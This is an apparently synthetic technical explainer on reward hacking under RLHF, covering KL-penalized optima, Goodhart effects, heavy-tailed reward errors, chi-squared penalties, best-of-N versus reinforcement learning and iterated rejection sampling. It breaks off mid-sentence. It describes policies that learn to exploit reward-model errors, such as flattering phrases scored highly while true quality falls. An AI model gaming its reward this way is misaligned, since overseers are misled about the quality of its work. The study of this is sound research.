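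The density ratio of an answer under this policy is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Since $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, the ratio can be as large as $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$, unless the answer's probability gets close to 1 first. Halving $\beta$ squares this limit. If the scores span 10 points, the limit is about 22,000 at a $\beta$ of 1 and 485 million at 0.5.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, compares two outputs in a form that doesn't require $Z$:

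$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the base policy produces two outputs equally often, the trained policy will produce the one with the higher reward score more often. When the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, this is the worse output.

### When the true reward stops rising

Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the formula for the optimum shows how each probability changes as the penalty weakens:

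$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]\big).$$

Multiplying by the true reward $r^*(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r, r^*).$$

The true reward therefore rises as long as the current policy's higher-scoring answers tend to be better than its lower-scoring ones. The covariance under the base policy determines only the first step. Replacing $r^*$ with $r$ turns the covariance into the variance of the scores, which is never negative, so the average score keeps rising even if quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues use the same identity to tune soft best-of-N. When scores are converted to percentiles, the best setting is the one where the covariance reaches zero.

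Suppose the base policy has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a plain answer half the time, with a score of 0 and a true reward of 0. Almost all the rest of the time, it gives a good answer, with a score of 1 and a true reward of 1. Once in a million times, it gives an exploit, which scores 10 but has a true reward of −1. The optimal policies are:

| $1/\beta$ | Good answer | Exploit | Average score | True reward | Covariance | KL divergence (nats) |
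|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.01% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 72.2% | 1.2% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1.3 | 66.1% | 15.9% | 2.25 | 0.50 | −2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 37.3% | 54.4% | 5.81 | −0.17 | −4.1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 99.1% | 9.92 | −0.98 | −0.14 | 13.7 |

The true reward peaks almost exactly at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy produces the exploit nearly every time, about a million times as often as the base policy does.

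Best-of-64 with the same reward model has an expected true reward of about 0.9999. It returns the exploit at most 64 times in a million and otherwise almost always finds a good answer. Best-of-n would need about 693,000 candidates to return the exploit half the time. The policy at $1/\beta = 1.3$ has a KL divergence of 1.9 nats, roughly the most that best-of-16 can reach, but returns the exploit 16% of the time. Policies with similar KL divergences can therefore have very different risks of returning the exploit.

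In the comparison between the two answers, the exploit scores 9 points higher but starts out about 500,000 times rarer. It becomes as likely as the good answer when $9/\beta$ equals $\log 500{,}000$, or 13.1, which gives a $\beta$ of 0.69. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer still, it would catch up at a $\beta$ of 0.45. Rarity gives much better protection under best-of-N, which would need a thousand times as many candidates to find the rarer exploit.

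Malik and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their main PPO runs. At that value, a one-in-a-million exploit would need a lead of only 0.66 points. If training always reached the optimum, hardly any reward model would be safe to train against.

### How training finds an exploit

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, partly because it can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. A run that scores 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit. Exact gradients wouldn't speed up training toward the optimum much. In the three-answer example, with a separate logit for each answer, the first update raises the good answer's logit about 26,000 times as much as the exploit's, because the increase is proportional to an answer's current probability.

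Some high-scoring strings are so unlikely that no training run would sample them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an optimization method from adversarial-attack research to search for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 7B Chat. Outputting this sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

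In practice, exploits are more likely to grow out of common behavior. Suppose an exploit combines six flattering phrases, each of which appears independently in 10% of the base policy's answers. All six then appear together in one in a million answers. Policy gradient training can reinforce the phrases before it ever samples all six together, because it can reward answers that contain only one or two. If training raises the frequency of each phrase fivefold, to 50%, all six appear together in 1.6% of answers, about 16,000 times as often as before.

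A tabular policy couldn't do this because it learns about each complete answer separately. A neural network applies what it learns from one answer to similar answers and to other prompts. The three-answer example therefore exaggerates how easily training finds an isolated error, but when errors vary by degree, training can move toward the larger ones gradually.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

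Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart originally made the remark about monetary policy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later categorized the ways it can happen, and two of their categories matter most here.

In *regressional* Goodhart, independent noise in the scores makes the true reward improve by less than the score does. In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between score and quality changes at extreme scores, so evidence from ordinary answers no longer applies.

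If the true reward and independent noise are both normally distributed, exponential tilting shifts their means but not their variances. The covariance between score and true reward then stays at $\sigma_r^2$, the variance of the true reward, however weak the penalty becomes. By the covariance identity, the average true reward therefore never falls as the penalty weakens. In the exploit example, the covariance starts at 0.25 but turns negative because of an extremal effect as exploits become common.

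Errors in real reward models probably depend on the quality of the answer. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and study the average true reward of answers that score above a threshold $m$. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and $a$ is larger than $b$, this average approaches

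$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

as the threshold rises. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, independent errors turn 80% of a high score into true reward. If the reward model tends to overrate better answers, with $c = 0.25$, the share falls to 71%. If it tends to underrate them, with $c = -0.25$, the share is 100%.

In all these cases, the correlation between score and true reward among the selected answers falls to zero, even though the true reward keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A developer who finds little correlation among top-scoring answers therefore can't conclude that optimization has started to lower the true reward.

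Their other example is less reassuring. The true reward follows an exponential distribution, so it is never negative. The error's tail falls off only as a power of its size, and large errors occur mostly on poor answers. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers falls toward zero, the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so how common large errors are matters less here than which answers they occur on. If the probability density of an error of size $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, the average true reward above a threshold of 10 is about 0.01. If it falls as $1/x^4$, the average is about 0.001.

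### Small average error, large loss

In the exploit example, the policy trained at a $\beta$ of 0.5 does 1.98 points worse than one that always gives the good answer, even though the reward model looks nearly perfect on the base policy's answers. On those answers, it correctly orders 99.9996% of pairs of different answers, and its root-mean-square error $e$ is 0.011. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) state the general problem in their paper's subtitle, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret".

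A low enough error $e$ guarantees low regret when there are finitely many answers and the base policy can give all of them. The error on any single answer is at most $e/\sqrt{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$, since a larger one would push the average above $e$. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer therefore has a regret of at most $2e/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the base probability of the rarest answer. If that answer has a one-in-a-million probability, keeping this limit below 0.1 requires $e$ to be below 0.00005. Long texts can be far less likely, so no achievable test error would give a useful guarantee for every possible policy.

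A better bound depends on how far the policy has moved. Best-of-N's average error is at most $e\sqrt{N}$, and a trained policy's is at most $e\sqrt{C^\pi}$, where the coverage number $C^\pi$ is the density ratio of the trained policy to the base policy, averaged over the trained policy's answers. At $\beta = 0.5$, $C^\pi$ is about 983,000, so the bound is 10.9 points. The actual average error is also 10.9 points, because nearly all the base policy's squared error comes from the exploit, and the trained policy gives the exploit nearly every time.

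No algorithm can avoid this kind of loss entirely. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues consider any method that has only the base policy and a fixed reward model to work with. For any method of this kind, and any coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a case where the method falls short of some policy with that coverage by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,e\sqrt{C}.$$

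When $e$ is 0.01 and $C$ is 400, the unavoidable loss in the worst case is 0.05. More computation doesn't reduce it, because the loss comes from a lack of information about the true reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso asked whether keeping the KL divergence small prevents this kind of failure. Their answer depends on the tail of the score distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}$ times this probability goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every positive $t$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

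They prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a very high score $t$ and raise the total probability of answers above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(r>t)}.$$

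With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ rises.

If the probability of a score above $t$ under the original policy is $1/t^3$, a new policy can raise the average score by more than 10 points by giving answers that score above one million once in 100,000 times. This requires a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.0003 nats. If the scores instead follow an exponential distribution, raising the average from 1 to 11 requires at least 7.6 nats.

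If scores are heavy-tailed, the normalizing constant $Z$ in the exponentially tilted policy is infinite at every $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no maximum. If the true reward is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, policies can reach arbitrarily high scores while their true reward stays near the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that such policies exist but do not show that training produces them.

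If errors are light-tailed and independent of a true reward that has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This happens because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Since the true reward and the error are independent, the error's factor cancels, and the true reward is distributed as if the policy had been optimized for it directly.

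Independence is a strong condition, and it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every quality level. In a counterexample from the paper, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with true rewards between −1 and 1 get normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all others are scored without error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher scores can't raise the average true reward much above 1, whereas with independent errors of this kind it would keep rising.

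The researchers tested real reward models for heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 Llama-generated texts looked approximately normal, as did a Pythia-based reward model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random sequences were heavy-tailed. These samples are too small to show much about events rarer than about one in 10,000. A reward model with a limited input length cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. But the exploit example also has a highest score, and it still fails badly at a low $\beta$.

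If errors are light-tailed, their independence from quality would rule out the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues therefore think errors and quality are dependent in practice. A policy optimized for high scores may produce features that the reward model overrates and people dislike. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

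In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the tail directly by making a reward model's scores more extreme without changing their order. They raised the size of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO and a KL penalty, and tracked quality with a stronger reward model.

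With the stretched scores, the stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base, while the training score generally kept rising. All four versions would pick the same answer in best-of-N, so only the spacing of the scores could have caused the difference. The researchers chose extreme powers as a stress test, though, and don't suggest that ordinary reward models have such tails.

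### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence, written $\chi^2$, is the coverage number minus one. It averages the density ratio, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm, so a few greatly amplified answers can dominate chi-squared. In the exploit example, the policy at a $\beta$ of 1 has a KL divergence of 0.21 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 137. A policy that always gives the good answer has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1. The policy with 1.2% exploits is therefore closer to the base policy than the harmless one in KL, but much farther from it in chi-squared.

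Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to bound the change in true reward from below. They assume that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the base policy's behavior, and that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does. They assume nothing about independence. Let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta r^*$ be the changes in average score and average true reward, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma_*$ the standard deviations of the two under the base policy. Then

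$$\frac{\Delta r^*}{\sigma_*} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts $\rho$ times the true reward from the score. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square-root term.

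In the exploit example, $\rho$ is 0.99976. At $\beta = 1$, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.2107, and the actual gain is 0.2108. At $\beta = 0.5$, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.48, which is also the actual loss. The bound is this tight because nearly all the reward model's error is in one answer.

A developer would have trouble using the bound here because they would have to estimate $\rho$. A sample of 10,000 answers from the base policy has a 1% chance of containing the exploit. If the sample misses the exploit, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The bound can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both the score and the true reward, but the bound doesn't guarantee a positive gain for any policy.

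*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by training the policy to maximize a lower bound on its true improvement. The penalty depends on the policy's average score, the distribution shift, and the correlation, so uncertainty about the correlation remains a problem.

### Why theory favors chi-squared over KL

Replacing the KL penalty with $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ changes the optimal policy to the one that the pessimistic selection rule targets. Above a threshold score, the density ratio grows linearly rather than exponentially with the score, and it can't exceed $1 + (r_{\max} - \bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the base policy's average score. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the exploit is only 20 times as likely as under the base policy, and the true reward is about 0.9999. The exploit becomes more likely than the good answer only when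 $\beta$ falls to about 0.00002.

The same penalty also gives a guarantee that the policy is nearly as good as any well-covered alternative. Let $\pi^*$ be a better policy with coverage number $C^*$, and set $\beta$ to $e/\sqrt{C^*}$. The trained policy could lose by moving to answers where the reward model is wrong, but its possible error grows with the square root of its coverage number, while the penalty grows in direct proportion to it. Adding up the terms gives a regret of at most

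$$2e\sqrt{C^*}.$$

This is within a constant factor of the unavoidable loss of $\tfrac14 e\sqrt{C}$. In the exploit example, the policy that always gives the good answer has a $C^*$ of 2, so the regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.031. The actual regret is about 0.002. The guarantee again depends on an accurate value of $e$, which a rare exploit makes hard to measure.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a guarantee of this type for training on a fixed set of preference pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and true rewards are bounded, the data need to cover only one good policy. Guarantees for KL-penalized methods generally require data that cover every policy that training might reach. The paper also shows that covering one good policy is not enough without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

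The advantage of chi-squared over KL shrinks if the policy can't move far. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL is worse in the worst case, but that the two divergences stay close when the available policies can't deviate much from the base. The choice between them may therefore matter little in a short training run.

Chi-squared also rules out the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart, provided that the scores have finite variance. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the average score can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The policy that gained more than 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. Zhang and colleagues prove similar limits for Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$, when the tail of the score distribution falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$.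 They also show that best-of-N's average score grows at most about as fast as $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. These results limit how far the score can rise but don't guarantee that the true reward rises with it.

In the experiments with stretched scores, Rényi penalties prevented the collapse, and the stronger model's rating typically rose and then leveled off. The same contrast appeared in an attack that passes a policy's token numbers directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the reward model may receive nonsense. The comparison somewhat favors the Rényi penalties. All the runs with stretched scores used a coefficient of 1, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL for the same policy, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A better-tuned KL penalty might have done well too.

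Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the coefficient separately for each penalty. In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model provided the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.07 over five runs. Both penalties prevented most of the damage, but the difference between them is too small to show which is better.

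For agents that act over many steps, the effect of a penalty also depends on what it compares. An ordinary RLHF penalty compares the trained and base policies' choices in each situation, but small changes in those choices can lead to very different situations later. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. With a penalty on differences in individual doses, the true reward was about the same as the base policy's, at −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared. Penalizing differences in how often the policies reached each combination of patient state and dose raised it to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot whose complete answer counts as a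 single action.

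## Best-of-N, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning compared

With both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the harm from an imperfect reward model depends largely on how strongly the method optimizes the score. At the same average score, the two methods have given answers of similar quality. But reinforcement learning can reach scores that would take best-of-N an impractical number of candidates, and it also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the score.

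### Early comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts and fitted reward models to human comparisons of the summaries. They optimized harder against the reward model by raising N in best-of-N and by lowering the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ in PPO. At a given average reward, human labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, but the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from its starting point. The researchers mention this result in an appendix without showing the data.

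The team also optimized until quality fell. Light PPO training improved the summaries, but with stronger training the labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One of the overoptimized policies had a KL divergence of 250, while best-of-N reached only 6.6 nats with 2,048 candidates, the most they tried. Even within that range, selecting by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner than selecting by a reward model did, and at a much lower level of quality.

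*WebGPT* (2021) describes GPT-3 models that browse the web before answering a question. The baseline was a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only to imitate human demonstrations. People preferred best-of-64 answers over the baseline's answers in 68% of comparisons, and a PPO-trained policy's answers over the baseline's in 58%. These rates correspond to Bradley-Terry score differences of 0.75 and 0.32.

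The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. Best-of-64 gets 64 attempts at each question, and because browsing is unpredictable, more attempts turn up more websites, which the reward model can judge with hindsight. PPO also needs careful tuning. Best-of-64 would keep these advantages even with a perfect reward model. Only one suggested reason concerns errors in the scores. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-N policies, so it may have been more robust to best-of-N selection than to PPO.

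How the team measured quality supports that last reason. To save on human labels, they often used a second reward model, trained on separate data. It predicted human preferences well, but they vouch for it only when no policy had been trained against a reward model with reinforcement learning.

### Two curves for true reward

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human labelers, which let them track quality much more closely as optimization increased. In their main comparison, they kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and ran PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

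Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, and setting their derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
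|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| True reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Best-of-N loses its entire gain at twice the distance where the gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at $e$ times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

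An example with illustrative, not fitted, values shows how differently the curves can behave. It uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-N, and $a = 0.59$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N peaks at a true reward of 1.25 after 6.25 nats, with about 1,400 candidates. Reinforcement learning has gained only 1.02 at 6.25 nats and peaks at 1.41 after 49 nats. The best-of-N curve returns to zero at 25 nats, but reaching 25 nats would require about 200 billion candidates.

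The best-of-N formula passed an unusually strict test. The researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted well the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 candidates (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, both because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training, and because the researchers used mostly default PPO settings.

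They link the two coefficients to the two kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, and the amount by which $a$ falls short of that slope measures the regressional effect, in which part of every gain in proxy score is noise. They attribute the $b$ term, which eventually turns the curve downward, mainly to the extremal effect, which occurs as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on.

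Larger reward models did better under both methods. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same $a$ for every reward model size and vary only $b$. With $a$ fixed, the formula makes the peak very sensitive to reward model quality. In the illustration, cutting $b$ by a tenth nearly doubles the KL divergence at the reinforcement learning peak, from 49 to 95 nats, and raises the peak by 25%, compared with 11% for best-of-N.

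More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were barely better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster.

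### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the score. This is partly why PPO seems slow both to improve the policy and to degrade it when judged by KL divergence alone.

If training teaches a policy to begin every answer with a phrase that the base policy used once in a thousand answers, and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. That is as much as best-of-2,700, even if the phrase has no effect on quality. Best-of-N only reweights answers by their rank, so it makes such a phrase more common only if the phrase comes with a higher score. PPO also builds each update on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas the divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N.

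Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while KL divergence stays low. In the earlier three-answer example, the rare exploit made up 16% of answers at 1.9 nats.

Within PPO, KL predicted the gold score much better. When the researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. A stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

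The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, which agrees with what Stiennon and colleagues saw with human labelers. But PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N. An imperfect reward model can therefore work better for training than for selection if someone stops the training in time. Knowing when to stop requires some measure of true reward.

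Selection can also fail at small N if the scorer is poor enough. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested best-of-N on simulated robot tasks, where the candidates were noisy copies of one action. On a drawer task, a single noisy action earned 755 points, and a perfect scorer would have raised this to 898. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, selection earned only 530 points from N = 16 onward. With one trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single action at every N.

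The same paper shows that scorers with similar pairwise accuracy can differ greatly as optimization targets. On held-out pairs, a scorer given camera images had an accuracy of 0.87, and one given the simulator's state had 0.88. When a planner searched hard for high-scoring actions, it earned 283 points with the image scorer and 504 with the state scorer.

### Rejection sampling as a kind of policy gradient

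Rejection sampling fine-tuning seems to belong with supervised learning, because the policy imitates selected answers. For right-or-wrong scores, though, it is very close to policy gradient. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that one can treat it as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for kept answers and 0 for the rest. The expected update on a prompt is then proportional to

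$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

A reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones gives exactly twice the expected policy gradient of a 0/1 reward. The ±1 reward is double the 0/1 reward, minus one, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient because probabilities sum to one. With unlimited samples for each small step, penalizing wrong answers would therefore only make the step larger. Any other difference must come from small samples or from how an algorithm reuses and reweights them.

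*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured that difference on mathematics problems. In each iteration, the policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final results. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains only on the correct answers. Like PPO, RAFT++ also corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the answers and clips overly large updates. Plain Reinforce uses rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, without subtracting an average.

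| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The figures are average accuracies on three mathematics tests. RAFT++ came within one percentage point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO on both, so imitating good answers gave nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning here. The correction and the clipping helped only when used together, and RAFT with the correction alone did worse than plain RAFT.

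RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations and then slowed. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are, had dropped quickly, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety. Its KL divergence also rose faster than GRPO's early on, so training on selected answers does not necessarily keep the policy closer to its starting model. Letting the probability of good answers rise further before clipping kept the entropy higher and improved later results.

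Since a checker supplied the rewards, the comparison says little about which method would exploit a learned reward model more.

### Which bad samples to discard

The same experiments suggest that plain Reinforce is hurt by problems where all four answers are wrong, because it lowers the probability of all four without having a better answer to reinforce. Dropping these problems gave the largest improvement of any single change that Xiong and colleagues tried with Llama. Dropping the problems with four correct answers did little by itself. A version that drops both kinds of problem, which they call Reinforce-Rej, averaged 56.4 with Qwen and 28.5 with Llama, about the same as GRPO.

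They conclude that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because of this filtering, since GRPO makes no update when all of a group's scores are equal. Dividing by the standard deviation added little once the filter was in place.

One of their tests fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the average reward should remove the groups in which every answer is wrong, just as GRPO does, yet Reinforce with only that change moved further from the starting policy and didn't reach a higher reward. The filter clearly helps, but it can't fully explain the difference between GRPO and Reinforce.

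### Repeated rounds multiply the limit

A single round of best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely. If the policy then learns to imitate the selected answers perfectly, a second round with the same reward model can multiply an answer's probability by up to N again. After $k$ rounds, an answer can be at most $N^k$ times as likely as it was under the original policy.

The result is in fact exactly best-of-$N^k$. Each candidate in the second round is already the best of N, so the best of N such candidates is the best of $N^2$ original samples. Ten rounds of best-of-4 involve only 40 candidates per prompt but amount to best-of-1,048,576. In the example with a one-in-a-million exploit, where the base policy gives good answers half the time, the effect is:

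| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent N | Exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0004% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6.3% | 0.87 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 23% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 65% | −0.30 |

A developer who watched the first five rounds would see only improvement. Real training wouldn't follow the table exactly, because a policy can imitate only the answers it samples. With 4,096 answers per round, the first round has a 0.4% chance of including the exploit. The table is more realistic for errors built from common habits, which each round can strengthen a little.

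With right-or-wrong scores, selection stops once the policy gives only answers that the checker accepts. If the base policy's answers pass with probability $p$, keeping every accepted answer makes each one at most $1/p$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, however many rounds follow. With a reward model that gives finely graded scores, selection continues because the model almost always scores some answers higher than others.

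Collecting new human labels and training a new reward model between rounds should reduce the harm. Gao and colleagues work out by how much, assuming that their curve applies afresh in each round and that the distances add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds then gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Using $k$ rounds instead of one adds a gain of $b\,d\log k$. This offsets the $b$ term but does not change $a$, so new reward models would not remove the loss from ordinary noise. The formula can't hold for very many short rounds, because it would imply unlimited gains, and the paper did not test it.

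### Training a policy to imitate best-of-N

Selection can also be used to train a policy to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would have returned. This avoids generating N answers for each user, and if the imitation is accurate, the density ratio is still at most N.

The target is a known distribution, with a density ratio of about $Nu^{N-1}$ at percentile $u$ of the base policy's scores, so training can aim at it directly. Minimizing the KL divergence from the trained policy to this target is the same as maximizing

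$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log u(y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{N-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

This is the usual penalized objective, except that the logarithm of the percentile replaces the score and N sets the strength of the penalty. The new reward has a maximum of zero, so an exploit that scores 10 points above every other answer gets hardly more reward than one that scores just above them. The objective mainly discourages answers near the bottom of the ranking, where the logarithm is very negative.

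*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several methods of this kind. Sessa and colleagues combine the KL divergences in both directions between the policy and the best-of-N distribution. Amini and colleagues estimate the distribution of scores under best-of-N and update the policy to match it. Gui and colleagues, and Pace and colleagues, build training objectives from the best and worst answers in each sample.

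The protection depends on always computing the percentiles from the original base policy. If a developer recomputes them from the newly trained policy after each round, the limits multiply, as they do in repeated rejection sampling.

### When training on a learned reward beats training on the data

Optimizing against a reward model is dangerous, so it needs a justification when a policy can learn directly from the human comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each answer by $\beta$ times the logarithm of its density ratio. A separate reward model can't contain any information about human preferences that the comparisons lacked.

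Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as training directly on the human comparisons, provided that policies and reward models can express the same set of scoring functions and the optimization is exact. In practice, using a separate reward model often helps. They compared ordinary DPO with an online version, in which the policy writes 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The reward model was trained from the same starting checkpoint and on the same human comparisons as the ordinary DPO policy.

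A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones, averaged over three runs:

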